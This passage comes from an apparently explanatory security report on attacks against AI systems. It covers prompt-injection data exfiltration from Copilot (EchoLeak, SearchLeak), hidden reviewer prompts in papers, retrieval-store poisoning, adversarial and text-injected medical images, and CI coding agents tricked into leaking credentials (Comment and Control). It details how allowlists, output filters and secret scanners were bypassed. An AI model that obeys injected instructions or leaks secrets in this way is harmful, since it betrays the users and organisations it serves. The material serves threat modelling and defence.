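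The last boundary was between the browser and the internet. Copilot's page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. The browser sent Teams an address on the attacker's server with the data in it, and Teams fetched it. Aim Labs had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation from the attacker first.

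The email also told Copilot not to mention it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed nothing beyond what looked like a broken link or image. "Zero-click" is accurate in that nobody had to open the email or click on anything, although the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email up.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database, gives EchoLeak a critical CVSS base score of 9.3. Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring, deployed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June 2025, the day Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly. Customers did not need to take any action. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw and, according to Ravia, confirmed that no customers were affected.

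Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak against a live product. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data from a production system, but Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's own claim is narrower and easier to defend. He says earlier attacks needed a user to point the chatbot at a malicious source, or could extract only restricted kinds of data. He also says that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. If so, a company that buys such an assistant has to rely on the supplier for controls against this kind of attack and should record that dependence in its threat model.

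### SearchLeak

A year later, Microsoft had to close a similar attack chain. *SearchLeak* (2026), which the security company Varonis published on 15 June, describes an attack on the same product's enterprise search function that needed one click and no planted document.

The victim received a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a search query. When the victim clicked it, Copilot treated the query as an instruction and carried it out with the victim's access to mail, calendar and files. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection. It falls between direct and indirect prompt injection because the attacker wrote the text, but it arrived in the field meant for the user's words. Separating retrieved documents from the user's request might have stopped EchoLeak, but it would not have helped here.

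In Varonis's demonstration, Copilot found an email with a security code in its subject line and put that subject line into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image markup into plain text, but it ran only after the model had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as the model produced it, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search would fetch an address supplied by anyone.

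The last step closely resembles the Teams step in EchoLeak. In both cases the list of permitted sites worked as intended, but a site on it would forward a request to any other site. Varonis recommends checking these lists for services that fetch addresses on request, and cleaning the model's output as it is displayed rather than afterwards. A diagram of the council's application that shows an arrow from the chat window to a "trusted" domain is therefore incomplete until someone has checked what that domain will fetch.

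Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) states that the company had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers need to do nothing and that nobody was known to have exploited it. Microsoft rates the flaw "Critical" on its own scale but gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it judged that the attack needed no action by the user. Varonis's account supports Microsoft's view that the attack does need user action, since it begins with a click. Microsoft's lower score may still understate the danger to an office, because the link leads to a real Microsoft site and ordinary phishing filters let it pass.

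Varonis has also found one-click attacks on the consumer version of Copilot. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that in one of them, called CoSnitch, the researchers kept asking the assistant why it had blocked an action until its explanations showed them a way around the block.

### Changing a decision without stealing data

A document can lead an application to give its user a bad recommendation even if the application can't send anything out. The best-documented attempts come from scientific peer review, where some reviewers ask a language model to assess the manuscript. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to such models in their papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, then searched the preprint server arXiv and found 18 papers with hidden text of this kind. In ten papers the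 instructions were to write a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The hidden text in the other three listed strengths for the review to praise and trivial weaknesses it might admit.

Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint servers. He treats his count of 18 as a lower bound, because an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. A keyword search also misses any phrasing that the searcher doesn't think of.

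Some authors defended the hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that authors setting a real trap would request something useless to themselves, such as a review of a different paper, whereas these instructions consistently favoured the authors who hid them. This seems to refute the defence, though it does not show that every author planned a fraud. The wording is nearly identical in several papers, which suggests to Lin that people copied it from one another.

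The 18 papers are observed attempts, but Lin does not report that any of them changed a real review. The evidence that the method can work comes from experiments, including one cited by Lin in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It.* (2025), a paper on AI-written reviews, describes another experiment, on 26 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference, in which carefully written hidden text reliably changed the tone of reviews from four commercial models. In Lin's own tests, however, the hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for negative or critical comments. The result therefore depends on the reviewer's request as well as on the attack, so *Publish to Perish* (2025) sets out to test hidden instructions across different reviewing prompts, papers and models.

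To detect hidden text, Lin suggests extracting the text directly from the file, running character recognition on an image of the same page and comparing the results. White lettering appears only in the extracted text. This check should catch most tricks that rely on the parser reading text a person can't see, but it doesn't help against visible persuasion. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports an experiment in which rewriting papers, without changing their scientific content, raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. That gain is modest, but the rewriting leaves no hidden text to find, and an author may have done nothing more than edit the paper well.

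Lin also says that job applicants have put white text in their CVs to deceive automated screening, but he gives no count or success rate, so the effect on hiring is unknown. If the trick works, the employer may not notice, because a system that passes 20 of 200 applications to a manager will still pass on 20. An honest applicant pushed down to twenty-first place will receive the usual rejection.

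Invoice fraud may not require any instruction to the model. A fraudster could intercept a genuine invoice and replace the supplier's bank account number. The parser and the model can both work correctly and still return the fraudster's number, because it is the number on the page. A fraudster could also alter an invoice so that the page displays a total of £1,200 while the extractable text contains £12,000. A clerk who opens the PDF would see the smaller sum, but the service would propose the larger. Lin's comparison would catch the mismatched totals but not the replaced account number, so the accounts-payable service takes account numbers only from its supplier register.

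### Poisoning a retrieval store

A stored document can also do harm long after it arrives by giving the model false information. The cleaning company's tender might state that a competitor has lost its insurance. If an official later asks about the competitor, the retriever may select that sentence and the model may repeat it as fact. A filter that looks for instructions won't catch the sentence because it doesn't contain any.

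In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identify two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retrieval condition is that the passage's embedding must be similar enough to the question's to rank it among the *k* chunks given to the model. The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the passage. These conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank very high but contain no answer, while a convincing argument for a false answer may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. The researchers therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one for each condition.

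PoisonedRAG assumes an attacker who can add texts to the store an application searches for answers, but cannot read the store or query the model. For each target question, the attacker chooses a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the name of OpenAI's chief executive, and plants five passages meant to produce it. In the test on Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, the store held 2,681,468 genuine texts. The system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions, while five rival attacks each succeeded on less than 70%.

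That result dates from the period of GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and the test conditions favoured the attacker. Hu and colleagues argue that tests of this kind used documents too short to need splitting and assumed that the user would ask exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. When they split documents into chunks, as a real system would, the strongest of four earlier attacks succeeded on only 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books. Rewording the questions lowered the earlier attacks' success rates by a further 40–50%. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) also finds that success depends heavily on chunk size and on reranking, in which a second program reorders the retrieved chunks by relevance.

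These obstacles give less protection against an attacker who prepares for them. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write passages that still work when a chunk boundary cuts them in two or a user rewords the question. Planting one passage per question, averaging about 31 words, succeeded 88% of the time against a system built on Llama 3. Rewording the questions reduced that rate by 7%, and with reranking the attack still succeeded on 78% of questions. The attack succeeded 86% to 92% of the time across a range of other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the attackers had no access to the target systems.

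*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested newer models in 15 attack scenarios and reports that the attack succeeded in 7 against GPT-5.3 (46.7%), 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60%) and 14 against Llama 4 (93.3%). The two-scenario gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude may be chance, but the gap to Llama 4 is less likely to be. The test also measured whether the answers passed on harmful content. Claude's did in only 6.7% of cases, since it often acknowledged a planted document without giving usable instructions. All these rates assume that the planted documents have already reached the model. On one of the paper's document collections, the retriever returned the necessary documents together in only 44.4% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 11.1%.

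The size of the store matters as well. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single document per question. Each was written as a news update that explained why the old answer no longer held and named several authorities for the new one. They tested this attack on four small open models, with 100 questions from each of three standard sets. In the main experiments, the store contained only the genuine passages linked to those questions, plus all 100 planted documents.

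| Question set | Genuine passages in the store | Planted share of the store | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 44–47% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 1% | 61–63% |

In the first of these stores, nearly half the documents were false. Success was lowest in the largest store, but the question sets differ in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that size was the reason. Lu and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the configurations they tested and leave open whether an outsider could add documents to any particular store. Anyone who bids for a council contract can add to its collection of tenders, while a store of signed board minutes may accept documents from only two people. For public sources, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

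Reported rates also depend on what counts as success. *Architecture Matters* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the false answer and does not give the correct one. This excludes answers that mention the planted claim in order to refute it, which a simple search for the false answer would count as successes. The paper also includes agents that can search several times before answering. Their later searches may find a planted passage that the first one missed, but may also find the genuine document that contradicts it. The council would learn more from a test on its own store, with its own chunk size and questions officials have actually asked, than from any of the published percentages.

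## Who can tamper with medical images, and what does the AI then report?

A hospital's imaging software gets most of its input from the hospital's own scanners, so an attacker has to reach an image somewhere between the scanner and the AI tool, whereas anyone with an email address can send an invoice to the wholesaler's service. An attacker who reaches an image can forge it so that it misleads people as well as software, alter its pixels so that it misleads only the model, or write text on it for a vision-language model to read.

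### From the scanner to the radiologist

Suppose a patient has a chest CT at a hospital that uses an AI tool to detect lung nodules. The scanner's workstation sends the DICOM files over the hospital network to the PACS, which forwards a copy to the AI tool. The tool converts each image to the size and brightness range its model requires, runs the model and returns the result. If the model finds a suspicious nodule, the worklist software moves the case up the queue. A radiologist then opens the scan and the AI result in a viewer and writes the report.

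| Point on the path | What an attacker could do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scan made elsewhere | Alter or replace it before it arrives | Possession of the disc, or a login at the other clinic |
| Scanner's workstation | Change images at the source | A login on the workstation |
| Hospital network | Alter unencrypted images in transit | A device placed in the path of the traffic |
| PACS | Add false images, or copy and replace stored ones | A network connection if the service accepts anyone, otherwise a login |
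| Conversion before the model | Change the brightness, size or compression | An administrator's rights on the AI server |
| Link to an outside model provider | Change the image or the prompt | Control of the computer that sends them |
| AI result and worklist | Change the finding or the priority | Write access to the results |

Scans made elsewhere deserve particular attention because outside radiologists often supply them on unprotected discs, as Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They also warn that a malicious browser extension could alter what a doctor sends to an online model. An attacker who can write to the results can change them directly, without deceiving the model.

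### Why a DICOM service may accept anyone

Before two DICOM programs exchange data, they set up a connection called an association. The requesting program gives its own name and the name of the program it wants to reach. A server may reject names it doesn't recognise, but the names are sent unencrypted and anyone can copy them, so a recognised name doesn't prove who is connecting. A separate field can carry credentials such as a password, but the standard makes this field optional and lets the server ignore it. The standard recommends encryption but doesn't require it.

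Vendors decide how secure a new installation is. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) installed four PACS servers and two image viewers from five vendors for *Is That Really My X-Ray?*. None of the six enforced authentication. Most started an unencrypted DICOM service by default, probably because somebody has to obtain and install a valid certificate before encryption will work. Enforcing authentication would also cut off any old scanner that doesn't support it, so a hospital may have its own reasons for leaving it off.

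Once connected, a program can use standard commands to test the connection (C-ECHO), search the archive (C-FIND), retrieve images (C-GET), send them to another address (C-MOVE) and upload new ones (C-STORE). The standard does not require a server to set separate permissions for testing the connection and copying the whole archive. In the default installations that Yaben and colleagues tested, any program that connected could use every command. C-STORE is the most relevant to tampering because an outsider who can use it can add a false scan to a patient's record.

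### What the internet scans found

Yaben and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark also measured how many DICOM services are reachable from the internet. In January 2026 they scanned the whole IPv4 address space three times, on five network ports that DICOM software commonly uses. They checked the vulnerable services again in April and May. Their program requested an association without proof of identity, sent a C-ECHO and stopped without searching for patient data.

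At first, 6,646 addresses appeared to offer DICOM. Many were probably decoys, such as honeypots, which imitate a vulnerable system to record attacks. The researchers discarded 1,419 addresses that offered DICOM on more than three of the five ports, because real installations rarely do. They discarded another 1,194 whose replies lacked a software identifier that the standard requires, and a few dozen that repeated the request back or sent the wrong kind of reply. These checks removed 2,625 addresses in total, or 39%.

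Of the remaining 4,021 services, 42 refused the association. The other 3,979 accepted both the association and the test command without encryption or authentication. Judging by the version numbers they reported, 1,551 services had known, remotely exploitable flaws. About 700 ran versions of the common OFFIS DCMTK toolkit with a flaw that had been public since 2022.

About half the services had disappeared by April, but the researchers attribute this mostly to temporary installations and changing addresses. Only 87 of those still reachable showed signs of an update. The team then notified those responsible and scanned again in May. Fewer than 5% of the changes between April and May left a service meaningfully less exposed, and the researchers can't tell whether their warnings caused those changes. Most vendors responded with resistance or scepticism, and one filed the report as spam.

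None of this is evidence that anyone has tampered with a scan. A server that accepts a test command from a stranger would probably accept an upload too, but the researchers chose not to try. They could link only five addresses to hospitals, and four of those were unreachable by May. The others may belong to clinics, laboratories or vets. During the disclosure campaign, the team learned of 147 honeypots imitating one DICOM product, so some addresses may still be decoys. However, the paper cites earlier work in which a similar number of servers exposed more than 16 million personal records, so it is unlikely that most of the servers in this study hold only test data.

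The team also ran two honeypots of its own for 324 days. It recorded 15 attempts to list every patient, 12 of them from a single academic institution, and no attempt to retrieve an image. These honeypots imitate only part of DICOM and are easy to recognise, so the result provides little evidence about how often attackers upload false scans.

The regional hospital can take its PACS off the internet or put remote access behind a virtual private network. Neither measure stops attackers who are already inside the hospital's network, and no internet scan can detect them.

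### Forged scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to add lung nodules to CT scans, or remove them, and to blend the change into the surrounding tissue. With a hospital's permission, they also hid a small computer on its radiology department's network and intercepted scans, which were not encrypted.

Three radiologists who didn't know about the forgeries diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added nodules and found none in 94% of the scans with nodules removed. After learning of the attack, they were still wrong about 60% of the added nodules and 87% of the removed ones. The forgeries also fooled an AI screening tool.

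The study covered one disease and three readers, but it shows that an attacker can get the necessary access. The attacker needed a few minutes alone with a network cable but did not need a password. Because the radiologist and the AI tool see the same forged image, neither is a check on the other. An older scan of the same patient might reveal the forgery, unless the attacker has altered it too.

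### Pixel changes that only the model notices

An adversarial example leaves the image looking the same to the radiologist. Let *x* be the original image, *y* the correct finding and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that rises as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that

maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

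The bound *ε* keeps the change *δ* small. If *ε* is 16/255, each pixel of an ordinary greyscale image can become lighter or darker by at most 16 of 255 steps. To find *δ*, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel. They move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then repeat. Computing the gradient requires access to the model itself. An attacker without it can run the same search on publicly available models and hope that the result also works on the target.

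Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues brought this problem to doctors' attention in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). Their attacks misled skin cancer and chest X-ray models more than 90% of the time, according to Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Finlayson's team also considered who would want to do this, and pointed to medical billing. If an insurer's software decides from an image whether to pay for a treatment, a dishonest clinic could alter the image before submitting it, without having to break into anything, because it already holds the image.

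Image conversion can weaken such an attack. CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, and software maps a chosen range, called the window, to shades of grey. With a window 400 units wide, a change of 25 units moves a pixel by about 16 grey levels out of 255. With a window of 1,500 units, which suits lungs better, the same change moves it by only about 4. Changes to values outside the window disappear, because the software shows them all as plain black or white. Resizing then averages neighbouring pixels, and compression discards fine detail. An attacker who alters a file in the PACS therefore has to anticipate the conversion, while one who controls the AI server can alter the image afterwards.

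Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska use this fragility to detect attacks. They add slight random noise to an image and run the model again. The result for a genuine image hardly changes, but the result for an attacked one tends to move back towards the correct answer. The method flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones, averaged over three classifiers, three sets of images and four standard attacks. At that rate, a hospital with 200 scans a day would get about six false alarms daily, probably with no real attacks. An attacker who knew about the check would also try to make the attack survive added noise, which the standard attacks are not designed to do.

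Conversion can also cause errors by itself. In *CoDA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of shading, window, contrast, size and compression that would mislead a model while the image still looked plausible. They did not edit individual pixels. They tested four medical models, including Rad-CLIP, that match images to short text descriptions. Under the most damaging settings, Rad-CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.0% on chest X-rays and from 93.0% to 50.5% on brain MRI. The CT results mean less because the four models scored only 50% to 57.5% on unaltered scans, where random guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%.

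The attacker in *CoDA* has to control the conversion and see the model's scores over many attempts. In a hospital, an administrator of the AI server might be able to do both, but few other people could. A software update might change the conversion settings by accident. The experiment doesn't show how likely such a change is to cause errors, because it searched for the worst settings instead of sampling ordinary ones.

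Pixel attacks aimed at a particular model need the most access. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues used an image generator to redraw X-rays so that disease classifiers failed, in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026). On a task with one disease, the classifiers' AUROC, a measure of how well they rank sick patients above healthy ones, fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Clinicians read 95.9% of these images as they had read the originals, but only 73.8% when the classifier looked for many diseases at once. In the remaining quarter or so of those many-disease cases, the clinician's reading changed too, so the classifier's new answer is not clearly a mistake.

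This attack requires gradients from the classifier. An intruder with a laptop in the radiology department normally couldn't obtain them, but a supplier's employee could, and so could anyone if the product is a rebranded public model.

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) makes a less demanding assumption about the attacker, who can alter an image before it reaches a vision-language model but knows nothing of the model's internals and can query it rarely or not at all. A person who handles discs from an outside clinic has that much access. The attacker develops the attack on four public models and changes only the background of the scan. The paper reports wrong but plausible diagnoses from all six other models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though attack scores were lower on those two than on most of the smaller models.

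The exact scores are unreliable. GPT-4 was the judge, the text and the tables give different values for the same comparison, and two columns of ultrasound results have "predicted" in their headings. Three medical interns also rated the quality of the altered images at an average of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means the changes are noticeable, although the paper calls the changes imperceptible. It is reasonable to conclude that such attacks can transfer to large commercial models, but not to give a percentage.

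### Words in the picture

A vision-language model can also read, so an attacker may need only a written instruction and no mathematics. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image, then repeated the request with an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself, or in an image shown just before it.

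| Model | Cancers missed, no instruction | Cancers missed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that none of these models was fit to diagnose cancer unaided, but the instructions made all four much worse across 594 attacks in total. Faint lettering that a person would probably overlook worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Using a second copy of the model to look for malicious content did not solve the problem. Adding ethical instructions to the prompt helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

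Those models date from 2024. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (July 2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested a similar attack using 100 surgical video clips and some newer models. With false text on screen for the whole clip, overall accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for o4-mini-high and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Showing the text only at the start of a clip also lowered accuracy for all four.

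The effect worked in both directions. In clips with no bleeding, a false caption reporting bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust and sometimes flagged that the text did not match the video. That may be a sign of progress, but it still got half the answers wrong. It dates from 2025, and its successors would need testing before anyone could assume they are either safe or equally weak.

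The attacker in the surgical study needs access to the video as it passes from the endoscopy equipment to the model. This is hard to get inside an operating theatre, though less so when the video is sent to a cloud service. Adding text to a still image is easier, because whoever prepares the disc can do it with ordinary editing software.

Pathologists also often write on glass slides with a pen for innocent reasons, to mark a tumour or to note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. For *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues asked five German pathology institutions to check at least 100 random cases each. On average, 18.1% of the slides had pen marks, and two thirds of the marked slides had readable text. The EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden that co-led the work, says the paper has since appeared in *NEJM AI*.

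The team then tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on slides from 72 patients, making 3,888 observations. In three of the four tasks, the models had to judge how far a tumour had spread, count the affected lymph nodes or identify a mutation. All three models copied the slide's label and ignored the tissue, so they scored 0% when the label was wrong. With a correct label, the two Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%.

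In the fourth task, the team put the logo of an invented "National Prostate Cancer Center" on slides of ovarian cancer, and the logo of an invented ovarian centre on slides of prostate cancer. Accuracy fell from 18–43% without a logo to 0–9% with one. Telling the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels made no significant difference.

Pathologists' notes are usually right, so a model that relies on them may do well in everyday use. It will also do well in a hospital's acceptance test if the notes are still visible on the test slides. The hospital would then believe it had bought an independent second opinion, when the tool was only repeating the pathologist's. Testing the tool on the same slides with the notes covered would reveal this and take little extra work.

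### How much should a hospital worry about pixel attacks?

Researchers who study adversarial examples tend to treat them as an urgent danger to patients. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that attackers increasingly target radiological images, with adversarial attacks among their methods, but their incident figure, nearly 50 million patient records exposed in the United States in 2022, is for data breaches. Pal and colleagues argue more cautiously that an inconspicuous change to an image could affect care because AI tools now sort worklists and support diagnoses.

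In the pen-mark study, by contrast, Clusmann and colleagues called malicious prompt injection in medicine hypothetical so far, because no vision-language model was licensed as a medical device when they wrote in December 2024. They considered a clinician's own scribble "a far more realistic threat". Ransomware attacks, however, have already forced hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances. Yaben and colleagues cite the 2024 attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare.

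The access table supports the sceptics, because someone who can alter a scan on the hospital network can usually also delete it, swap it for another patient's or encrypt the whole archive for ransom. All of these are easier than a pixel attack, and ransom makes more money. Subtly changing the pixels is worth the trouble only if a person viewing the image must not notice the tampering, or if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer from the software.

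Two situations fit that description. In the first, the billing fraud that Finlayson's team described, the attacker owns the image and has money to gain. In the second, a tool acts before any person has looked at the scan, for instance by removing apparently normal scans from the radiologist's list. If the regional hospital used its nodule detector in that way, an altered scan could mean that no one reads the scan of a patient with cancer. As long as a radiologist reads every scan, the same attack would at worst delay the case or lend false support to a wrong impression.

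For the hospital in the example, ransomware should probably rank first, followed by misleading labels and mixed-up or replaced images, with pixel attacks well below them. Encrypted and authenticated connections would block an intruder on the network, whatever kind of change they intended to make. They would not help against a dishonest clinic or a pen mark, because in both cases the image is already misleading when it enters the system.

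### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, including imaging software. Its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued in 2023 and revised since, recommends that manufacturers include a threat model in their application. They should model the whole system in which the device works and state their assumptions about its surroundings. The FDA considers hospital networks hostile, and advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker on the network can alter, drop and replay messages. Under this advice, the nodule detector's manufacturer could not trust the PACS simply because it is inside the building.

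The guidance also recommends that manufacturers judge security risks by how easily someone could exploit them, because past incidents don't give a usable probability. The wholesaler's team reached much the same conclusion about invoice fraud. The guidance is not binding, but since 2023 US law has required makers of connected devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the software components they use. That list would help a hospital check whether it runs one of the outdated DICOM toolkits. A separate FDA draft from January 2025 on devices that contain AI includes poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead a model among the threats to consider.

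In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs. This includes measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article also requires resilience to errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. A misleading pen mark involves no attacker, but it seems to fall under this second requirement.

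These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law moved the date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to state the minimum security measures their software needs, including protection against unauthorised access.

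A manufacturer can meet that obligation in its manual and still ship a product with authentication switched off. When Yaben and colleagues reported exposed services to vendors, some vendors blamed customers for misconfiguring them. The researchers also found 85 installations in medical settings of uncertified products, for which a regulator may never have seen a threat model.

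## How can a code repository take control of a coding assistant?

Many software projects invite strangers to contribute, whereas an attacker who wants to alter a scan first has to reach a hospital's network or its discs. Suppose a small company uses GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, to publish a library for reading calendar files. Anyone with an account can report a fault by opening an issue, or propose a change by opening a pull request. The company's developers use coding assistants on their own machines, and an agent in the CI pipeline answers new issues. The assistants and the agent all read what strangers write and can run commands.

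### What the assistant reads and what it can reach

On a developer's machine, the harness combines the developer's request with the project's instruction files, which tell assistants how to work on that project, and sends them to the model. The model outputs a request to read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, either immediately or after the developer approves it, and adds the result to the next prompt. If the developer has cloned (copied) somebody else's repository, a stranger wrote the files, the instructions and any error messages the code produces.

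In the CI pipeline, an event such as a new issue starts the workflow. GitHub assigns a temporary computer, called a runner, and supplies the secrets the workflow needs. The harness puts the issue's title and text into the prompt. The model may then call tools, and the harness posts the outcome as a comment, a label or a change to the code. In a fully automated setup, nobody approves any of these steps.

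| | Developer's machine | CI pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the assistant | The developer | Often a stranger, by opening an issue or pull request |
| Files within reach | Usually everything the developer's account can open | The repository and whatever else is on the runner |
| Keys within reach | Login keys, cloud credentials, access tokens | The repository's access token, the model provider's key, other workflow secrets |
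| Network | Usually open | Depends on the runner's rules |
| Right to publish | Whatever the developer may publish | Comments, often code changes, sometimes releases |
| Human check | Permission prompts | None, unless someone must approve each run |

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, identify the likely victim by asking who writes a text and whose agent reads it. Maintainers write the README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers, and visitors' assistants read it, so a malicious README harms visitors. Strangers write issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' own agents read them, so the project is the victim. GitHub's web pages don't show comments written in HTML, the markup language of the web, but most agents receive them. An agent can therefore read text that the maintainer doesn't see, as with white text in a PDF.

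Agents of this kind are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September search of GitHub that found about 30,300 workflow files mentioning Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 mentioning OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 mentioning Google's Gemini CLI Action. Some of these workflows may be inactive or closed to outsiders, so the number of exposed projects is probably smaller.

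### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three such agents. He had developed the attack with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) first describes the attack on Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. The tool copied the title of each pull request into its prompt, so Guan wrote a title that told the model to run commands and report the results. The agent had the workflow's secrets in its environment and no restriction on its tools, so the results included Anthropic and GitHub credentials. The harness posted them as a comment on the pull request, formatted as a security finding.

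The attacker did not need their own server because GitHub carried both the instruction and the stolen keys. A rule against contacting unknown addresses would not have helped, since posting comments is part of the agent's job. The output also went into the workflow's log, which few people read but an attacker could check.

In much the same way, text in an issue's title and comments led Google's Gemini CLI Action to publicly post its own API key, the credential for Google's model service.

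GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack. A maintainer had to assign the issue to it, so Guan hid the instructions from the maintainer in an HTML comment below a harmless request. GitHub had also added three protections. The first filtered secrets out of the environment in which the agent ran commands, but those commands could still read the secrets from other processes on the same runner. The second scanned outgoing changes for credentials but did not detect encoded ones. The third was a firewall that limited the agent to approved sites, but these had to include GitHub itself, and the credentials left in an ordinary pull request. In EchoLeak, the data also left through a service that the product had good reason to permit.

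All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them, but their fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical (CVSS 9.4) and paid $100. It blocked the one command Guan had used and said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google added warnings to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report because it could not reproduce the attack. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub paid $500 and described the exposure as a known architectural limitation that it was working to reduce.

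Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, but he argues that the method still works in principle because other commands can read the same secrets. He recommends allowing only the few tools an agent needs. A reviewer that only reads code may not need to run commands.

When Lyons (2026) reported the story in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. A project can pin its workflow to a particular version of an agent, and Guan knew of users still on a vulnerable one. Without an advisory, they had little reason to upgrade.

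By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository. Some projects choose a different trigger that supplies the secrets, and most AI agent integrations need that trigger, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. The company with the calendar library can check its exposure by reading the workflow file, which shows which events start the agent and which secrets it receives.

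### Reasonable decisions that are unsafe together

Guan's attacks on Anthropic's and Google's tools began with a stranger's text going straight into a prompt. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, doesn't think a better filter on that text would solve the problem. He attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in those companies' own repositories and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and says the actual flaws are in the harness.

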